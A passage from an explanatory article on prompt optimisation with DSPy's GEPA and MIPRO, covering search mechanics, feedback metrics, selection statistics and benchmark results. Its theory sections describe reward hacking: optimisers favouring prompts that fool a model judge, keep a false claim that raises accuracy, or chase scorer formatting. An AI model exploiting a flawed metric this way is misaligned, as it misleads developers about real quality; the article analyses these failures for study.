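3. chooses one of the parent's modules, taking them in turn
4. runs the parent on a small batch of training examples and collects the module's inputs and outputs, the scores and the written feedback
5. gives all this to the proposer model, along with the module's current instruction, and gets a new instruction back
6. makes a copy of the parent with the new instruction, called the *child*, and runs it on the same batch
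7. discards the child if its batch score is no better than the parent's, and otherwise adds it to the pool and runs it on every validation example
8. returns to step 2 until the budget runs out, then returns the program with the highest average validation score.

The batch in step 4, which contains three examples by default, filters out children before they use many rollouts. With 100 validation tickets, a child that fails on the batch uses 6 rollouts (3 for the parent and 3 for the child), while a child that passes uses 106. Suppose the budget is 1,330 rollouts and one child in three passes. After the first 100 rollouts on the starting program, GEPA could try about 31 new instructions and run 10 of them on the full validation set. If it ran every child on the full set, it could try only about 12.

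Three examples make a rough filter. A child can pass because the judge was lenient with one reply, but the full validation will expose this. A good child that has bad luck on the batch is discarded, although the proposer may write something similar later. Agrawal and colleagues report that even with the filter, GEPA used most of its rollouts for validation, which only helps it choose between programs. It reached its best result after between 79 and 737 rollouts that the proposer could learn from.

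The proposer's prompt is fixed and fairly short. It directs the proposer to identify the task, record any specialised facts from the examples and feedback, and include any general strategy that seems to have worked. The facts have to go into the instruction it writes because the task model does not receive the feedback when it handles new inputs.

One program answers questions by searching Wikipedia twice, and its second search module started with the instruction "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query." With GPT-4.1 Mini, GEPA expanded this to more than a page. According to the new instruction, the first search often covers only one of the things the question is about, so the second query should look for what is missing. For instance, if the first search found the population of a small parish and the question asks about the wider region, the query should be something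 like "Madeira archipelago population in 2011". The Madeira detail seems to come from a training question. MIPRO's proposer sometimes copied such details too, but here the detail illustrates a general rule instead of replacing it.

### Choosing a parent

The obvious way to choose a parent is to take the program with the highest average. Agrawal and colleagues found that this tends to get stuck. In one of their runs, the search found an improvement at the first attempt and then spent the rest of its budget trying and failing to refine it. GEPA therefore looks at which programs do best on each validation example. Take three candidates and four examples, with scores simplified to 1 and 0:

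| Candidate | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 | Example 4 | Average | Examples where it is best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 and 2 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 and 3 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 4 |

GEPA keeps C because it is the only candidate that solves example 4, whereas a search that always picked the highest average would never pick it. GEPA then draws a parent at random, weighting each candidate by the number of examples on which it is best or tied for best. The weights for A, B and C are 2, 2 and 1, so A and B each have a 40% chance and C has a 20% chance.

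GEPA may remove a candidate before the draw even if it ties for best on an example. Suppose a fourth candidate, D, scored 1, 0, 0, 0. D would tie with A for best on example 1, but A also solves example 2, and D beats A on no example. D is therefore *dominated* by A, and GEPA removes it. The remaining candidates form a Pareto frontier.

If example 4 is the customer who can't log in to pay a bill, C's routing instruction may contain the one rule that handles such tickets. GEPA sometimes chooses C as a parent so that the proposer can keep that rule and repair the rest. Agrawal and colleagues compared selection methods using Qwen3 8B on four benchmarks. The average score rose by 12.4 points with Pareto selection, 6.1 when the parent was the candidate with the highest average, and 5.1 with beam search.

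The method also keeps programs that lead only because of a scoring error. If example 4 has the wrong label, C may lead on it only because C's instruction reproduces the error, and GEPA will still use a fifth of its attempts on C. An erratic model judge can have the same effect by giving a poor program the top score on one example by chance.

GEPA chooses the final program by its average score, so it cannot choose C. If the run ended with these three candidates, the developer would get A or B, and neither handles example 4. C can contribute to the final program only through its descendants or a merge with another candidate.

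### Merging two lineages

GEPA changes one module at a time, so two lines of descent can each improve a different module. One may have a much better `Route` instruction and the other a much better `Draft` instruction. Merging combines both instructions in one program without calling the proposer.

GEPA considers a merge only if both candidates descend from a common ancestor, neither descends from the other, and neither scores below that ancestor. One lineage must also have changed at least one module that the other left alone. The merged program copies each module's instruction whole from one candidate. It takes the changed version if only one lineage changed the module, and the higher-scoring candidate's version if both did.

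Merging does not always improve scores. Agrawal and colleagues allowed at most five merges per run and found that merging raised the average over six benchmarks from 65.2 to 66.4 with GPT-4.1 Mini, but lowered it from 54.9 to 52.4 with Qwen3 8B. They suspect that the merges happened too early with Qwen3 8B, before the lineages had become different enough. DSPy enables merging by default, with the same limit of five.

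### Setting the budget

A developer must give GEPA exactly one of three limits:

- `max_metric_calls` caps the number of times GEPA may call the metric.
- `max_full_evals` sets the number of passes through the training and validation sets together. With 100 tickets in each, a value of 5 allows 1,000 metric calls.
- `auto` takes the value "light", "medium" or "heavy", and DSPy works out the number of calls from the number of modules and the size of the validation set.

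For a program with two modules and 100 validation examples, DSPy's *GEPA in depth* gives about 1,330, 1,740 and 2,045 metric calls for the three `auto` settings. "Heavy" makes only about 50% more calls than "light". DSPy advises developers to keep the validation set as small as they can while it still resembles the real work, and to put the remaining examples in the training set. If the developer supplies no validation set, GEPA uses the training set for both training and validation, as random search does. This suits only developers who want the best answers to those particular examples.

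The proposer model has its own setting, `reflection_lm`. GEPA calls the proposer far less often than the task model, and DSPy recommends a strong model for the proposer and a cheap one for the program. The proposer's calls can still cost more than all the rollouts.

### What the metric's author now writes

In DSPy, a metric for GEPA takes five arguments and returns a score with a piece of text. Here is the ticket metric in that form:

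```python
class PolicyCheck(dspy.Signature):
    """Decide whether the reply follows the policy. Quote any rule it breaks."""
    policy: str = dspy.InputField()
    reply: str = dspy.InputField()
    reason: str = dspy.OutputField()
    follows: bool = dspy.OutputField()

judge = dspy.Predict(PolicyCheck)

def ticket_metric(example, pred, trace=None, pred_name=None, pred_trace=None):
    routed = pred.team == example.team
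    verdict = judge(policy=POLICY, reply=pred.reply)
    score = 0.8 * routed + 0.2 * verdict.follows

    routing = "Correct team." if routed else (
        f"Sent to {pred.team}, should be {example.team}. {example.why}")
    drafting = verdict.reason
    if not routed:
        drafting += " The routing step chose the wrong team; do not fix that here."

    notes = {"route": routing, "draft": drafting}
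    feedback = notes.get(pred_name, routing + " " + drafting)
    return dspy.Prediction(score=score, feedback=feedback)
```

The scoring rule is the same as before, but the metric now also returns text and uses `example.why`, a short note from the person who labelled the ticket. Suppose `Route` sends billing the ticket from the customer who can't log in to pay a bill, and the reply follows policy. The old metric would return only 0.2. The new one would also return "Sent to billing, should be accounts. The customer is locked out, and accounts handles access." The proposer can use this to write a general rule about login problems. GEPA still works if a metric returns only a number, but the feedback it passes on is "This trajectory got a score of 0.2." The proposer still receives the ticket and the program's choice, but has to infer what was wrong with the choice.

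The `pred_name` argument names the module that GEPA is about to change. The metric uses it to send the routing note to `Route` and the policy note to `Draft`. In TextGrad, a model has to identify which step was at fault. Here the metric's author can specify part of that in advance, as in the line about the wrong team. The score should not depend on `pred_name`. GEPA calls the metric once for the whole program and again for the module, and DSPy logs a warning if the two scores differ. A judge that gives different scores on the two calls can also trigger the warning.

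The metric's author must therefore supply feedback that explains why an output was good or bad and what to do about it, as well as a score. The labellers must write reasons as well as team names, unless the company can generate the reasons automatically, which it often can. In the two Wikipedia benchmarks that Agrawal and colleagues used, the feedback listed the documents the program had failed to find. For a test of following precise instructions, it listed the instructions that the response had met and missed. For a task that weighed the quality of a reply against the leakage of private information, it gave the two scores separately. All of this information came from the scoring itself, but an ordinary metric would have discarded it. DSPy's documentation also suggests passing on error messages, logs and unit test results.

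DSPy's *Tutorial* on structured information extraction applies GEPA to a real dataset similar to the ticket example. The program has to classify messages about building maintenance and support by urgency, the sender's mood and the services involved. According to the tutorial, the metric gives each module its own feedback, as the ticket metric does for `Route` and `Draft`.

The explanation can be wrong even when the score is right. For example, a labeller may correctly assign a ticket to accounts but add the note "accounts handles everything to do with payment". The proposer may then turn the note into a rule that sends ordinary billing questions to accounts. GEPA will probably reject that instruction because its routing will match fewer of the labels, but only if the batch or the validation set contains enough billing questions.

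This protection doesn't cover advice about things the metric doesn't score. If the judge's reason adds that the reply should have apologised, the proposer may put apologies into the instruction, but the search will accept or reject the instruction on routing and policy alone. The apologies stay if they were added alongside a useful change, and a later rewrite can delete them without lowering the score. An author who wants apologies can mention them in the feedback, but the search will reliably favour them only if they also count towards the score.

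Feedback can also lead the proposer to a shortcut. One of Melcer and colleagues' best prompts for the logic puzzles included an instruction never to accept "unknown" prematurely and the false claim that every puzzle had a definite answer. The critic's feedback behind that prompt was mistaken, but accuracy rose because "unknown" was rarely the right answer. GEPA would also keep such an instruction, since it accepts or rejects a child by its score and never checks whether the instruction is true.

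## What theory says about selecting prompts on an imperfect score

The score of the prompt an optimiser selects can mislead for two reasons. The prompt may have scored well by chance on the validation examples, or the metric may reward something other than what people want. Using more validation examples reduces the first error but not the second.

### Luck in the winning score

Suppose a program handles exactly half of all possible tickets correctly, and a developer measures it on 150 of them, marking each right or wrong. The measured accuracy varies from one sample of tickets to the next, with a standard error of

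```
√(0.5 × 0.5 / 150) ≈ 0.041, or 4.1 percentage points
```

Suppose an optimiser compares ten candidates that all have a true accuracy of 0.5 and make their mistakes independently. Some will score above 50% by luck, and the optimiser keeps the one with the highest score. The largest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. With a standard deviation of 4.1 points, the winner will look about 1.54 × 4.1 ≈ 6.3 points better than it is, even though it is no more accurate than the other candidates. This effect is called the *winner's curse*.

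Real candidates differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is usually real. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, model this with two standard deviations, s for the candidates' true accuracies and e for the luck in measuring each one. On average, the real share of the winner's lead over the average candidate is

```
s² / (s² + e²)
```

If s is 2 points and e is 4.1 points, the share is about 19%. The best of ten candidates would then score about 7 points above the average on the validation set, and about 1.4 of those points would be real.

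These are averages, and a developer may also want a limit that the error will rarely exceed. Hoeffding's inequality gives one for a single candidate chosen before anyone looks at the examples. With n examples, the chance that its measured accuracy is wrong by at least ε is at most 2·exp(−2nε²). For k candidates, the *union bound* adds up the k chances. Setting the total to 5% and solving for ε gives

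```
ε = √( ln(2k / 0.05) / (2n) )
  = √( ln 400 / 300 ) ≈ 0.141     for k = 10 and n = 150
```

With 95% confidence, all ten measured accuracies are within about 14 points of the true ones. The limit grows slowly with the number of candidates, from 11 points for one to 19 for a thousand. A developer who worries only about scores that are too high can use the slightly tighter limit in *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization* (Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), which is 13.3 points for ten candidates.

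### Why the bound is usually too pessimistic

The union bound adds the chances as if no two candidates could get lucky scores at the same time. But all ten candidates run on the same tickets, so if the sample contains many easy ones, all ten scores rise together. If all ten candidates always gave the same answers, their scores would have the same error, and the limit for a single candidate would apply.

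Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) measured this overlap for 66 image classifiers in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with 62% if their mistakes had been independent. At that level of similarity, a test set could be used to evaluate about four times as many models with the same guarantee.

Candidates in a prompt search are often rewrites of one another and run on the same task model, so they should tend to get the same examples right and wrong. Those examples don't affect which candidate scores higher, so the noise in a comparison comes only from examples that one candidate gets right and the other gets wrong. Two independent candidates with accuracy 0.5 would differ in this way on about half the examples, and with 150 examples the difference between their scores would have a standard error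 of 5.8 points. In Hu and Tang's experiments, rewritten instructions differed from the originals much less often, and the reported figures imply a standard error of between 1.4 and 3.7 points for the same number of examples.

The calculation above also assumes that nobody used the validation examples to create the candidates. MIPRO and GEPA break this assumption because earlier validation scores influence what they try next. According to Mania and colleagues, the error in such an adaptive search grows, in the worst case, with √(k/n) instead of √(log k / n). Going from 10 to 1,000 candidates would then multiply the error by 10 instead of about 1.7. Researchers who collected new test images for heavily used benchmarks found little or no overfitting of this kind, so the worst case seems to be rare, at least for image classifiers.

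A bound that covers every possible prompt holds no matter how the optimiser searches. Akinwande and colleagues count |V|^L prompts of L tokens from a vocabulary V (a token is a word or part of one). With 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary, prompts of 20 tokens and 150 examples, the bound allows the true score to be as much as 86 points below the measured score, which makes it useless. They tighten it by replacing the count with the probability that a language model assigns to the chosen prompt, so natural wording gets a stronger guarantee than gibberish. For prompts used to classify images in the large ImageNet benchmark, this guaranteed an error of at most 32%, within 6 points of the measured error.

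The same method works less well on small samples. In *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025) tested prompts for detecting hate speech with Gemini 2.0 Flash, using up to 160 examples. Their best upper bound on the error was 46.8%, for the prompt "Is this hate speech?", which had an actual test error of 11.2%. A longer prompt, optimised for accuracy alone, made fewer errors in training (8.7% against 13.1%) but more on the test set (14.1%). Its bound was 163%, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 100%. For a developer with a few hundred examples, a separate test set is more informative than any of these bounds.

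### How much luck there is in practice

Hu and Tang measured the winner's curse in GEPA and MIPROv2 in October 2026, with Qwen3.5-4B as the task model and Qwen3.8-27B as the proposer. They compared each program's validation score with its accuracy on 600 examples that the optimiser never used. One task, TREC, was to classify questions by the kind of answer they call for, and the other, Banking77, was to work out what a bank's customer wants. These are the gains for GEPA, in percentage points:

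| Task and starting program | Validation examples | Gain on validation set | Gain on unused examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC, basic program | 16 | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| Banking77, basic program | 16 | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| TREC, already optimised | 16 | 25.0 | 1.6 |
| TREC, already optimised | 256 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| Banking77, already optimised | 16 | 25.0 | 4.1 |
| Banking77, already optimised | 256 | 3.7 | 1.9 |

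Sixteen examples is very few, but the rows for programs that GEPA had already optimised still give reason to doubt that the validation score shows progress when someone reruns an optimiser.

Luck distorted GEPA's scores more than it affected which program GEPA chose. With a budget of 2,250 metric calls, GEPA's real gain on TREC was 18.5 points with 16 validation examples and 19.0 with 256. The smaller set made each comparison less reliable but let GEPA try about ten times as many programs. MIPROv2, which drafts all its instructions at the start, benefited more from the larger set. Its real gain on TREC was 5.8 points with 16 examples and 11.4 with 256, although the larger set cost sixteen times as much to run.

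Hu and Tang also tried a small check on loops in which a Qwen model rewrote its own instructions. They scored the first and latest instructions on 64 examples the loop had never used. This removed the average bias from the estimated gain, but a single estimate was still typically wrong by about 6 points. Detecting a gain of a few points would take a few hundred examples.

A model judge that gives different verdicts on the same output adds another source of luck. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026), the optimiser chose its winner using such a judge's scores on 24 tasks, and the paper warns that the winning score is probably inflated. Scoring each output several times would average out the judge's inconsistency, but not the luck of which 24 tasks were in the set.

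### When the metric is wrong

Yang and colleagues often found that OPRO's training accuracies were 5 to 20 points higher than its test accuracies, but noted that this does less harm when every candidate prompt overfits to a similar extent. Faults in a metric also do less harm when they shift every candidate's score by a similar amount, because the optimiser uses only the ranking.

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, provides useful notation for this. The work is a single-author preprint from September 2026 with no new experiments on language models, so its value lies in its definitions and arguments. For a candidate p:

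```
J(p)  = average intended reward over all tasks
Ĵ(p)  = average score from the metric over all tasks
g(p)  = Ĵ(p) − J(p)

validation score − J(p)  =  [validation score − Ĵ(p)]  +  g(p)
                                      luck                gap
```

The *intended reward* J is what people actually want from the program. Nobody can observe J directly, so developers estimate it with expert reviews or independent tests, which are also imperfect. More validation examples reduce the effect of luck towards zero but don't change the gap g, which is meaningful only if J and Ĵ use the same scale.

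In this example, three candidates for the ticket program, A, B and C, all route 90% of tickets correctly and differ only in their replies. Under candidate C's drafting instruction, the model must quote the policy in every reply. The table compares two faulty judges. The lenient judge passes an extra 25% of every candidate's replies. The other judge scores A and B correctly, but when a reply quotes the policy, it often misses a forbidden promise elsewhere in that reply.

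| Candidate | Replies really within policy | J | Ĵ with the lenient judge | Ĵ with the judge that quotations fool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| B | 60% | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| C | 30% | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.90 |

The lenient judge adds 0.05 to every score, so B still scores highest and the error is harmless. The other judge adds 0.12 to C alone, so the optimiser returns C, the worst of the three. A larger validation set would make it more likely to choose C.

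In general, if the metric ranks C at least as high as B, then J(B) − J(C) can be no larger than g(C) − g(B). The loss therefore depends on how much the gap differs between candidates, not on its average size. This is why a judge can agree well with people on ordinary replies and still be a poor target for optimisation. Replies that quote the policy may have been too rare to matter when the company checked the judge, but an optimiser can make them common.

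The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) explains such failures through the Proxy Compression Hypothesis. A metric compresses many qualities into one number, so very different outputs, such as a valid proof and a fabricated one, can get the same score. Optimisation then favours whichever high-scoring output is easiest to produce. Wahi adds that compression alone doesn't make reward hacking inevitable, since one number can be enough to rank a particular task's outputs correctly.

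### Can a metric be safe to optimise?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a proxy, meaning a reward that stands in for the true one, could never produce a reversal like the one between B and C. They work in reinforcement learning, where a *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. Two reward functions are *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains policies π and π′ with

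```
Ĵ(π) < Ĵ(π′)   and   J(π) > J(π′)
```

If no such pair exists, they are *unhackable*. An unhackable proxy may score a better and a worse policy equally, but it never scores the worse one higher.

In their example, a robot should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth a true reward of 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic alone (true reward 1) above cleaning the other two rooms (true reward 2). A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot's policy is a fixed list of rooms. It ignores the kitchen, but cleaning the kitchen never adds enough true reward to reverse the proxy's ranking of two lists.

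This safety disappears once the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans only the attic gets a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1. One that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times out of ten gets a proxy reward of 0.9 and a true reward of 1.9. Random choice makes such small differences in proxy reward possible, and even a small difference can rank a robot that never cleans the kitchen above one that always does.

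A proxy reward is unhackable if switching to a policy that scores higher on it never lowers the true reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that, on the set of all stochastic policies (those that may choose actions at random), a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. The result holds even after excluding policies that score badly or act very randomly, because the remaining policies still vary continuously.

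The theorem does not carry over to prompts of limited length, because they produce only a finite set of policies. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 prompts of 100 tokens, and each gives the fixed task model one policy. The model may answer at random under that policy, but the optimiser can change the probabilities only by switching to another prompt. For finite sets of policies, Skalse and colleagues prove that every true reward has at least one unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it, provided that at least two of the policies behave differently.

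Such a proxy exists, but the company may not have written it. The judge that quotations fool is hackable on a set of just three candidates. But a hackable metric won't necessarily cause harm, because the pair it ranks in the wrong order may include prompts that the optimiser would never try. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition arguably too strict for this reason. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) also criticises it as too restrictive, because almost no proxy satisfies it over all stochastic policies. A developer needs only a metric that does not favour a bad candidate among the few dozen or few hundred that the search will test.

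### Prompts compared with training and sampling

Wahi compares three ways to optimise against a metric: prompt search, training the model's weights, and *best-of-n selection*, in which the model produces n answers to each input and the system returns the one with the highest score. Wahi shows it is only partly true that the method that can change the model's behaviour most is the most prone to reward hacking.

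The comparison measures change by the Kullback–Leibler divergence d, which is zero if the new policy gives the same answers with the same probabilities as the old one. It grows as the new policy favours answers that were unlikely before. Suppose the metric's error on a single output always lies within a range of width M. Then the gap can change from its starting value g₀ by at most

```
|g − g₀|  ≤  M · √(d / 2)
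```

If the ticket judge can only be too lenient, its error lies between 0 and 0.2, so M is 0.2. A change of d = 0.08 could then widen the gap by at most 0.04. At d = 2 the limit reaches 0.2, the whole range of the error, so it no longer restricts how much the gap can widen.

With best-of-n, d is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n. For four answers that is about 0.64, so the gap could widen by at most 0.11. Limiting a prompt's length does not cap d in this way, because one line, such as "quote the policy in every reply", can change every answer, while a page of advice may change almost none. A developer would have to measure d directly, which requires answer probabilities that providers of hosted models may not share.

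The bound is only an upper limit, so it can't rank methods by how far they move. Wahi gives a counterexample with three possible outputs, all worthless, of which the metric wrongly gives the second a score of 1:

| Policy | Probabilities of the three outputs | Distance d | Gap g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Method A | 0.70, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.280 | 0.15 |
| Method B | 0.33, 0.40, 0.27 | 0.013 | 0.40 |

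Method B takes a small step towards the faulty score, while Method A moves much further, away from it. The true reward is zero throughout, so the example shows the size of the gap but not a decline in quality.

Wahi can rank two methods only if one can produce every policy the other can, plus more. The larger set's worst gap is then at least as big. For example, a search over instructions and demonstrations can return every program that a search over instructions alone can, if it may leave the demonstrations empty. However, the wider search may not find the program with the worst gap.

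A calculation with five invented outputs shows that the harm from a faulty metric depends on which outputs it overrates. The starting policy has a true reward of 0.31. When the metric overrates rare, poor outputs, best-of-n first raises the true reward to 0.68, then lowers it towards 0.10 with thousands of samples. A restricted method that stands in for prompt optimisation ends at 0.60 because it can't concentrate on the rare outputs. When the metric instead overrates a worthless output that is already common, the restricted method lowers the true reward to 0.04. Limits on prompts may therefore protect against errors in scoring rare outputs but not against errors in scoring common ones.

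### Adapting to a fixed metric, and changing the metric too

In all these arguments the metric stays the same while the policy changes. Wahi calls this *fixed-evaluator adaptation*, and it describes a single run of any DSPy optimiser. If the company notices the quotations, rewrites the judge's prompt and starts another run, the process becomes *evaluator–policy co-adaptation*, in which the evaluator and the policy change in response to each other.

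Under a fixed metric, Ĵ is the same function in every round, so scores from different rounds can be compared. Repairing the judge changes Ĵ, so the company has to rescore its old candidates before comparing them with new ones. If the new judge is accurate, for example, candidate C's score falls from 0.90 to 0.78 even though its replies haven't changed. The repair also changes which of the judge's errors a prompt can exploit to raise its score. A judge that now marks down all quotations may reward vague replies that mention no rule.

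Repeated repair need not bring Ĵ closer to J. Wang and colleagues warn that evaluators and policies often settle on shared blind spots instead of removing them. This could happen at the support desk if the company tested each new judge only on replies from the current program, since the next program may write replies unlike any in the test. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) offers some evidence for a more hopeful view. It reports that changing agents and their evaluators together produced stronger agents than using a fixed evaluator, including on tasks with known correct answers.

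With either process, the company needs evidence that doesn't come from the judge it is optimising against. Wahi points out that new inputs and new evaluators catch different faults. Fresh tickets would expose a prompt that had memorised old cases, but quoting the policy would still fool the same judge. A person reading the replies could notice the forbidden promises, even on tickets the optimiser has already used.

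## Benchmark experiments on how much optimisation helps

The DSPy, MIPRO and GEPA papers report large gains on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with an agreed scoring rule. Other researchers who ran these optimisers in 2025 and 2026 found large gains on some tasks, no change on others and a few clear losses.

### The developers' results

In 2023, Khattab and colleagues reported that DSPy's optimised programs generally beat standard prompts containing a few examples by more than 25% with GPT-3.5 and more than 65% with Llama 2 13B. In 2024, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues reported that MIPRO beat the other optimisers they tested on five of seven programs with Llama 3 8B, by up to 13 percentage points. Some of the early gains came from getting the model to reason before answering, as in Khattab and colleagues' school maths experiment. Many current models do this without a special prompt.

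Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with MIPROv2 and with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method that changes the model's weights. GRPO has the model attempt each training problem several times (12 in these experiments) and makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely. The preprint of July 2025 covered four tasks:

- HotpotQA: answer a question by searching Wikipedia.
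- HoVer: find the Wikipedia articles needed to check a claim.
- IFBench: follow precise instructions, such as using a word at least three times. The test instructions are of kinds that do not occur in training.
- PUPA: get help from an outside model without revealing the user's private information.

These are the test scores, in percent:

| Task model | Method | HotpotQA | HoVer | IFBench | PUPA | Average |
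|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | Starting program | 42.3 | 35.3 | 36.9 | 80.8 | 48.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | MIPROv2 | 55.3 | 47.3 | 36.2 | 81.6 | 55.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | GRPO | 43.3 | 38.7 | 35.9 | 86.7 | 51.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | GEPA | 62.3 | 52.3 | 38.6 | 91.9 | 61.3 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | Starting program | 38.0 | 46.3 | 47.8 | 78.6 | 52.7 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | MIPROv2 | 58.0 | 48.3 | 49.2 | 83.4 | 59.7 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | GEPA | 69.0 | 51.7 | 52.7 | 94.5 | 67.0 |

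In the earlier version of the paper, GEPA's average lead over GRPO was 10 points. With GPT-4.1 Mini, GEPA gained an average of 14 points over the starting programs, and MIPROv2 gained 7. Agrawal and colleagues later added two sets of maths problems, AIME-2025 and LiveBench-Math, which changed these averages. In the final version, presented at ICLR in 2026, GEPA's average lead over GRPO is 6 points and its largest is 19, but GRPO did better on AIME-2025. The average gains over the starting programs are 13 points for GEPA and 5.6 for MIPROv2.

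Both versions also report that GEPA needed up to 35 times fewer rollouts than GRPO, which used 24,000 on every task. The 35-fold figure comes from IFBench, where GEPA reached its best result after 678 rollouts. But GEPA gained only 1.7 points there, and GRPO scored below the starting program. On HotpotQA and HoVer, where GEPA gained most with Qwen3 8B, it used between 6,400 and 6,900 rollouts, a little over a quarter as many as GRPO.

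GEPA scored 19 points higher than GRPO on HotpotQA, but GRPO training had raised the score there by only one point. The researchers tried several values for three of GRPO's settings by hand, and better settings might have narrowed the gap. GEPA also received more information than GRPO, since its feedback on HotpotQA identified the documents the program had failed to find, while GRPO received only scores. Because the experiment compares two complete methods, it can't show how much of the difference comes from changing prompts instead of weights.

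The comparison with MIPROv2 is closer to equal. The researchers ran MIPROv2 on its "heavy" setting, which took 2,270 to 6,926 rollouts depending on the task, and gave GEPA the same budget to within about 10%. Again, only GEPA received written feedback. Its prompts were up to 9.2 times shorter than MIPROv2's, mainly because they contained no demonstrations. This makes every later call cheaper, since providers charge by prompt length.

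### A replication on two newer models

Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, ran GEPA's official code on DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. Both models reason before answering and ran on Apple computers, and Claude Opus 4.8 was the proposer. The researchers also tested SkillOpt, an optimiser that writes a separate document of advice, called a skill, to accompany the prompt. It makes a few edits at a time and keeps them only if the score rises on a set of selection examples.

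Each search started from a one-line prompt. The researchers compared what each search produced with that prompt and with one they had written by hand, using 500 HotpotQA questions and 250 competition maths problems from MATH-500. They gave each HotpotQA answer an F1 score based on the words it shared with a reference answer, and required maths answers to match exactly.

| Task | Task model | One-line prompt | GEPA | SkillOpt | Hand-written prompt |
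|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | DeepSeek | 0.852 | 0.908 | 0.856 | 0.872 |
| MATH-500 | Qwen | 0.828 | 0.904 | 0.864 | 0.868 |
| HotpotQA | DeepSeek | 0.815 | 0.809 | 0.753 | 0.794 |
| HotpotQA | Qwen | 0.822 | 0.822 | 0.789 | 0.797 |

With both models, GEPA scored significantly higher than the one-line prompt on maths, and SkillOpt scored significantly lower on HotpotQA, after correction for eight comparisons. GEPA had no significant effect on HotpotQA, nor did SkillOpt on maths. With Qwen on HotpotQA, GEPA returned the one-line prompt unchanged, so all 500 answers were the same as the one-line prompt's.

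SkillOpt sometimes lowered the test score despite raising the validation score. With Qwen, its score rose by 15.6 points on the 100 selection questions but fell by 3.2 points on the test. With DeepSeek, it accepted one of 20 edits, which raised the selection score by only 0.8 points. That edit told the model to include qualifying phrases in its answers, which made them longer than the reference answers and lowered the test score by 6.2 points.

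A better prompt can also use more tokens. With Qwen, GEPA's maths prompt shortened the average response time from 143 to 99 seconds, but the prompt was so much longer than the original that total tokens per problem rose by 63%.

The HotpotQA results differ from those of Agrawal and colleagues, who reported gains of 20 to 31 points, but the two groups gave the model different tasks. In Agrawal and colleagues' program, the model had to search Wikipedia, and GEPA improved the prompts so that the second search looked for what the first had missed. Giummarra and colleagues gave the model ten paragraphs, including the two it needed, so there was no search to improve. The newer models also answered well from a one-line prompt before any optimisation.

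### Better strategy or a better-formatted answer

A prompt can raise the score by helping the model solve more problems, or by getting it to write its answers in the form that the metric accepts. GEPA's maths prompt for DeepSeek did a good deal of the second. It requires the model to output only the final answer in a box, to prefer exact values to decimals and to write multiple-choice answers in a set notation. The share of responses with a readable boxed answer rose from 90.4% to 94.0%. If nearly all the correct answers were in boxes, the scores break down like this:

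```
exact match = share with a readable answer × accuracy of those answers

before:  0.904 × 0.942 ≈ 0.852
after:   0.940 × 0.966 ≈ 0.908
```

With the old accuracy and the new share of readable answers, the score would have been 0.940 × 0.942 ≈ 0.886. So about 3.4 of the 5.6 points came from answers the scorer could now read. The other 2.2 points may also partly reflect notation, because a rounded decimal counts as wrong when the reference is a fraction. Giummarra and colleagues also attribute DeepSeek's gain mainly to a better match with the scorer.

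The cause of Qwen's gain is less clear. Of the 250 problems, 22 were correct only with GEPA's prompt and 3 only with the one-line prompt. One call timed out under each prompt, so failed calls don't explain the difference. But an exact-match score can't show whether the model reasoned better or only wrote its answers differently.

The HoVer results of Agrawal and colleagues are better evidence of improved strategy, because the metric checks which articles the program retrieved and there is no final answer to format. Qwen3 8B's 17-point gain must therefore have come from better searches.

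A gain in formatting is useful if other software reads the answer, but may be worth little if a person reads it. A developer can also get most of that gain without a search by stating the required format in the starting prompt. Any gain from a later search is then more likely to come from strategy.

### Chess puzzles

*Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,118 puzzles from the chess site Lichess, half for optimisation and half for testing. The model receives the position and a list of legal moves. Each puzzle has one to five moves to find, and the model must get all of them right. Formatting also affects the scores, because a reply that the scoring code can't read counts as wrong.

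The researchers tested GEPA, COPRO, MIPROv2, SIMBA, and BootstrapFewShot with and without random search. SIMBA is another DSPy optimiser, which derives rules by comparing successful and failed runs. They ran each optimiser on its recommended settings, so the budgets differed. Gemini 3.5 Flash was the proposer for the optimisers that needed one. All eight task models started with the instruction "Solve the chess puzzle by finding the single best move."

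With that instruction, the task models solved between 6% (GPT-4o Mini) and 32% (Muse Spark 1.2 Contributor) of the test puzzles. The strongest model in the study, Gemini 3.5 Flash, solved 55%. Every task model therefore had plenty of room to improve, but optimisation raised some scores, left some unchanged and lowered others. An instruction can remind a model to look for checks and captures, but may not help one that loses track of the board.

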